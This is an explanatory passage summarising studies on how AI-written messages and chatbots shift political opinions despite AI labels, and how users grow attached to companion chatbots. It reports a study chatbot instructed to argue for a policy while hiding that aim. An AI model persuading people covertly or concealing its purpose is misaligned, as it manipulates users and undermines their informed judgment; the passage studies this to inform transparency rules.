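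An AI's political messages persuade readers about equally well whether or not they believe a person wrote them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

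Conversation with a chatbot can also change people's minds when they know it is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points when it had no label and by 13.1 when it carried a prominent notice that it was an AI. The notice added no new information, since at least 98% of the people in each group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy and hide that it was doing so, and their views shifted by only 6.3 points. Knowing the chatbot's purpose protected people much better than knowing it was an AI, but the chatbot still changed their minds somewhat.

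Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. On this evidence, the rule may help against impersonation but will do little about persuasion.

People can know that something is a machine and still believe that it has a mind, and this may matter more for companionship. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who attributed more of a mind to Replika reported that it had a bigger effect on their relationships, for better or worse. But these people also tended to want company more, and nobody had assigned their beliefs at random. In Kirk's experiment, the warm versions made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious, by 5 points out of 100, but most participants still thought that it is not. Attachment therefore doesn't seem to require a settled belief in a mind, although the experiment can't rule out that a partial belief contributed.

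*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the response to seeing a face in a cloud. We still see the face after remembering that it is a cloud, and fluent, sympathetic language may similarly give the impression of a mind to someone who knows it comes from a machine. Users' remarks in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) suggest that people can have this impression and this knowledge together. One user told an AI companion that "it feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship". Another, who clearly knew what was listening, was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else".

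Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same warm chatbot and persuading a random half that it could not feel or care. If that half became just as attached as the rest, the chatbot's manner would be enough to cause attachment. A warning about the machine's nature would then protect companion users no better than it protected voters. Revealing hidden instructions, which worked for persuasion, would not help much either if the warmth came from training, because there might be no instructions to reveal.
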